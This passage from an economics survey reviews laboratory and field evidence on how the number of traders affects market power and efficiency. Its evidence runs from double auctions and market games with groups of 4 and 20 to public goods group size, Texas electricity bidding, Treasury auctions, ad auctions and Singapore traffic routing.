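A result for a related game helps explain why so few traders suffice in a double auction. In *Competition with indivisibilities and few traders*, Martinelli, Wang and Zheng (2022) show that when traders name both prices and quantities, every equilibrium with active trade is competitive if and only if at least two buyers and two sellers are willing to trade at every competitive price. If one of two such sellers asks for more, the buyers can go to the other, so each seller may supply a large part of the market and still have no power over the price. This is close to Ostroy's view that a trader's power depends on how hard she is to replace.

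The same few traders can have much more influence under other rules. Friedman and Ostroy (1995), in *Competitivity in Auction Markets*, compared several ways of organising laboratory markets. In one, traders could state only how much they wanted to buy or sell, and a clearinghouse worked out the price. A trader who holds back a few units there changes the price for everyone on her side, as a firm does in Cournot's model. This market produced outcomes that were far from competitive, while the ordinary double auction produced competitive ones. Friedman and Ostroy could explain both results with a theory that treats traders as if they knew each other's values. The outcome could therefore be competitive even if traders were not naive about their influence.

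*Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* changes traders' influence directly, in markets where the competitive price gives nearly all the gains to one side and the other side therefore has a strong incentive to move it. Prices still reached the competitive level when traders were told everybody's values and costs, but they consistently moved away from it when traders were given market power, whether or not they had this information. This is more direct evidence for the argument about influence than a comparison of small and large markets, where other things change as well.

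People also seem to use their influence less than they profitably could. In a call market, everybody submits one offer, and the market then clears at a single price. Cason and Friedman (1997), in *Price Formation in Single Call Markets*, found that traders' offers revealed more of their true values and costs than they would at equilibrium, especially when the traders were experienced. Traders also responded less than predicted to changes in how the market sets its price. If people shade their bids less than the theory assumes, a small market can be more efficient than its equilibrium, which leaves less room for improvement as the market grows.

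### Groups of four and groups of twenty

The clearest laboratory evidence that the number of players can matter comes from a game similar to Postlewaite and Schmeidler's trading posts. Duffy, Matros and Temzelides (2011), in *Competitive behavior in market games*, ran it with 168 students for 25 rounds. In the main experiment, half the students started each round with 200 units of the first good and 10 of the second, and the other half started with the reverse. Everybody did best with a mixture of both. The units students offered went into two pools, one for each good, and each student received a share of the other good's pool in proportion to her own offer.

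A price-taker would offer 130 of her 200 units. But a student in a group of four is one of two on her side of the market, so offering more units noticeably worsens the rate at which she trades, and she should offer only 95. In a group of twenty, she is one of ten on her side and should offer 125.

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Offer by a price-taker | 130 | 130 |
| Offer at the equilibrium with trade | 95 | 125 |
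| Students' average offer in the last five rounds | about 96 | about 122 |
| Predicted payoff, as a share of the competitive payoff | 84% | 99.6% |
| Students' payoff, as a share of the competitive payoff | 84% | 95% |

The students' offers followed the theory closely. Students held back when they had influence and acted almost as price-takers when they didn't. Their payoffs in the larger groups were somewhat lower than predicted, probably because individual offers still varied.

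As with Postlewaite and Schmeidler's trading posts, there is also a much worse equilibrium, in which nobody offers anything. A student who never trades gets only about 1/69 of the competitive payoff, whatever the group size. The worst-case ratio is therefore very bad for both group sizes, but every student chose to trade in each of the last five rounds of these sessions.

This gives some support to the view that worst-case equilibria are unrealistic, though participants may have traded partly because people who come to a laboratory expect to do something. In another part of the experiment, Duffy and colleagues gave 60 students goods in proportions that made not trading the only equilibrium. About two thirds of them traded anyway, usually in small amounts. Outside a laboratory, people who see an empty market can do something else.

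The comparison between the two sizes is also imperfect, because Duffy and colleagues reshuffled the groups of four after every round but kept the groups of twenty together, and they ran only three sessions of each size. But the difference in offers is large and in the predicted direction.

Heczko, Kittsteiner and Ott (2023), in *The Benefits of Auctioneer Competition*, study even smaller markets, with one or two sellers. In their experiment, 150 students in Aachen played the sellers, and computer programs played the buyers. Each seller had one item and set a minimum price. Costs and values were random numbers between 1 and 100. The buyers always bid in whichever auction was cheapest, which gave the sellers the same incentives as in the seller's version of Satterthwaite and Williams's double auction.

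With m sellers, a seller with cost c should add

(100 − c)/(m + 1)

to her cost. If her cost is 40, she should ask for 70 when she is alone and 60 when she has one rival. The number of buyers doesn't appear in the formula. Extra buyers make it likelier that she sells at a high price, but they don't change what she gains by asking for a little more.

The students' behaviour fits this pattern. As sellers, they asked for less when they had a rival who could take their place, but Heczko and colleagues found no evidence that they asked for more when there were more buyers.

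Merging two markets with one buyer and one seller each also increased total gains. At equilibrium, the formula implies a rise from 25 to about 37. Even if all sellers asked prices equal to their costs, total gains would rise from about 33 to 40, because a merged market can match buyers and sellers better. The measured gain from merging therefore overstates how much reduced influence alone improves efficiency. The experiment also provides no evidence about how human buyers would bid.

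### Large groups that share a benefit

In public goods experiments, people in large groups often contribute more than the theory predicts. The usual design is a common fund like the one described earlier, in which every member receives the same amount for each unit contributed. If this amount, called the marginal return, is below 1, a selfish person contributes nothing, whatever the size of the group.

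Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran this game with groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. According to the summary in *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, groups of 40 and 100 were more efficient than groups of 4 and 10 when the marginal return was 0.3, but size made no significant difference when it was 0.75.

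At first sight, this contradicts the idea that public goods get harder to fund as groups grow. But consider what a contribution does in this game:

| Group size | Giver gets back | Others gain in total | Payoff if all give ÷ payoff if nobody gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 40 | 0.3 | 11.7 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 29.7 | 30 |

The experiment varies the size of the group but holds each member's influence on any other member at 0.3, so this influence never becomes negligible. A gift costs the giver 0.7 at every size, but it gives the other members 33 times as much in total in a group of 100 as in a group of four, so generous people have a better reason to give in a large group.

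An earlier experiment separates the two. In *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, Isaac and Walker (1988) found that larger groups were less efficient when the marginal return fell as the group grew. The marginal return falls this way in the earlier example because the fund doubles contributions however many people share the result.

The positive effect of size also appears outside student populations. *Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision* reports an Internet experiment with 1,110 people from the general population, in groups of 10, 40 and 100. Groups of 100 were 10% more efficient than groups of 10, and a fourfold increase in size raised efficiency by 6%. The difference emerged as people repeated the game, and it arose because contributors gave larger amounts, not because more people contributed.

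These results show that purely selfish players are a poor model of people who can give small amounts to a fund. But they don't test Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem, which concerns projects where an equal share of the cost would be more than some members gain. A member who would lose by paying has a different reason to hold back than one who merely prefers to let others pay.

### Electricity, bonds, advertisements and roads

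Outside the laboratory, researchers can't assign values to people or enlarge a market by adding people with the same values. They have to estimate costs and values from data, and the markets they compare usually differ in more than size.

In the Texas electricity spot market, firms submitted schedules every hour showing how much power they would sell at each price. Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Multi-Unit Auctions*, used data on the firms' costs to work out which schedules would have been most profitable. Firms with a lot at stake bid close to these schedules. Smaller firms asked too much for additional power and so sold less than they profitably could have.

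The price-taking argument suggests the opposite. A small firm has almost no influence on the price, so it has no reason to manipulate it and should offer electricity at about its cost. Hortaçsu and Puller's explanation is that bidding well takes skill and effort, which are worth paying for only if a firm has enough electricity to sell. Small size can therefore also remove the reason to bid carefully. The theorems leave out this effect because they assume that every player finds her best strategy, however little she gains from it.

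Treasury auctions sell enormous numbers of identical bonds, but the five largest bidders have typically bought nearly half of an issue between them, or almost a tenth each on average. Swinkels' results assume that every bidder wants a negligible share, so they don't apply directly to an auction like this, however many small bidders also take part. The theory of large bidders shows that small bidders can't always offset the influence of large ones.

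This concentration doesn't prove that the welfare loss is large. A large buyer may hold back only a little, and a bond that goes to the wrong bank may be worth nearly as much to that bank as to the right one.

*Welfare Guarantees from Data* (Hoy, Nekipelov and Syrgkanis, 2017) bounds the loss in online advertising auctions without first estimating what each advertiser would be willing to pay. The general bound of 1.58 for first-price auctions allows for the worst possible pattern of competing bids. Auction records show the actual pattern, so a researcher can calculate how much a typical bidder could gain by changing her bid against it. On search advertising data, this method gave much better guarantees than worst-case analysis. It still assumes that advertisers bid nearly optimally, and the small firms in Texas did not bid that way. The results also show that these auctions are far from the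 worst case, but not that the number of advertisers is the reason.

Road traffic comes closest to having negligible players, since one car hardly affects any other. Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *How Bad Is Selfish Routing in Practice?*, used sensor data from thousands of students travelling to school in Singapore. Most of the students had little to gain by changing their route, and the estimated ratio of actual to optimal travel time was between 1.11 and 1.22. This is below the limit of 4/3 for linear delays and well below the limit of 2.15 for delays that rise with the fourth power of traffic. The ratio is still above 1, as expected if drivers ignore the small delays they cause to many others. The estimate depends on how well the data cover the routes students could have taken, and it describes a single city, so it can't show how the loss would change with more traffic.
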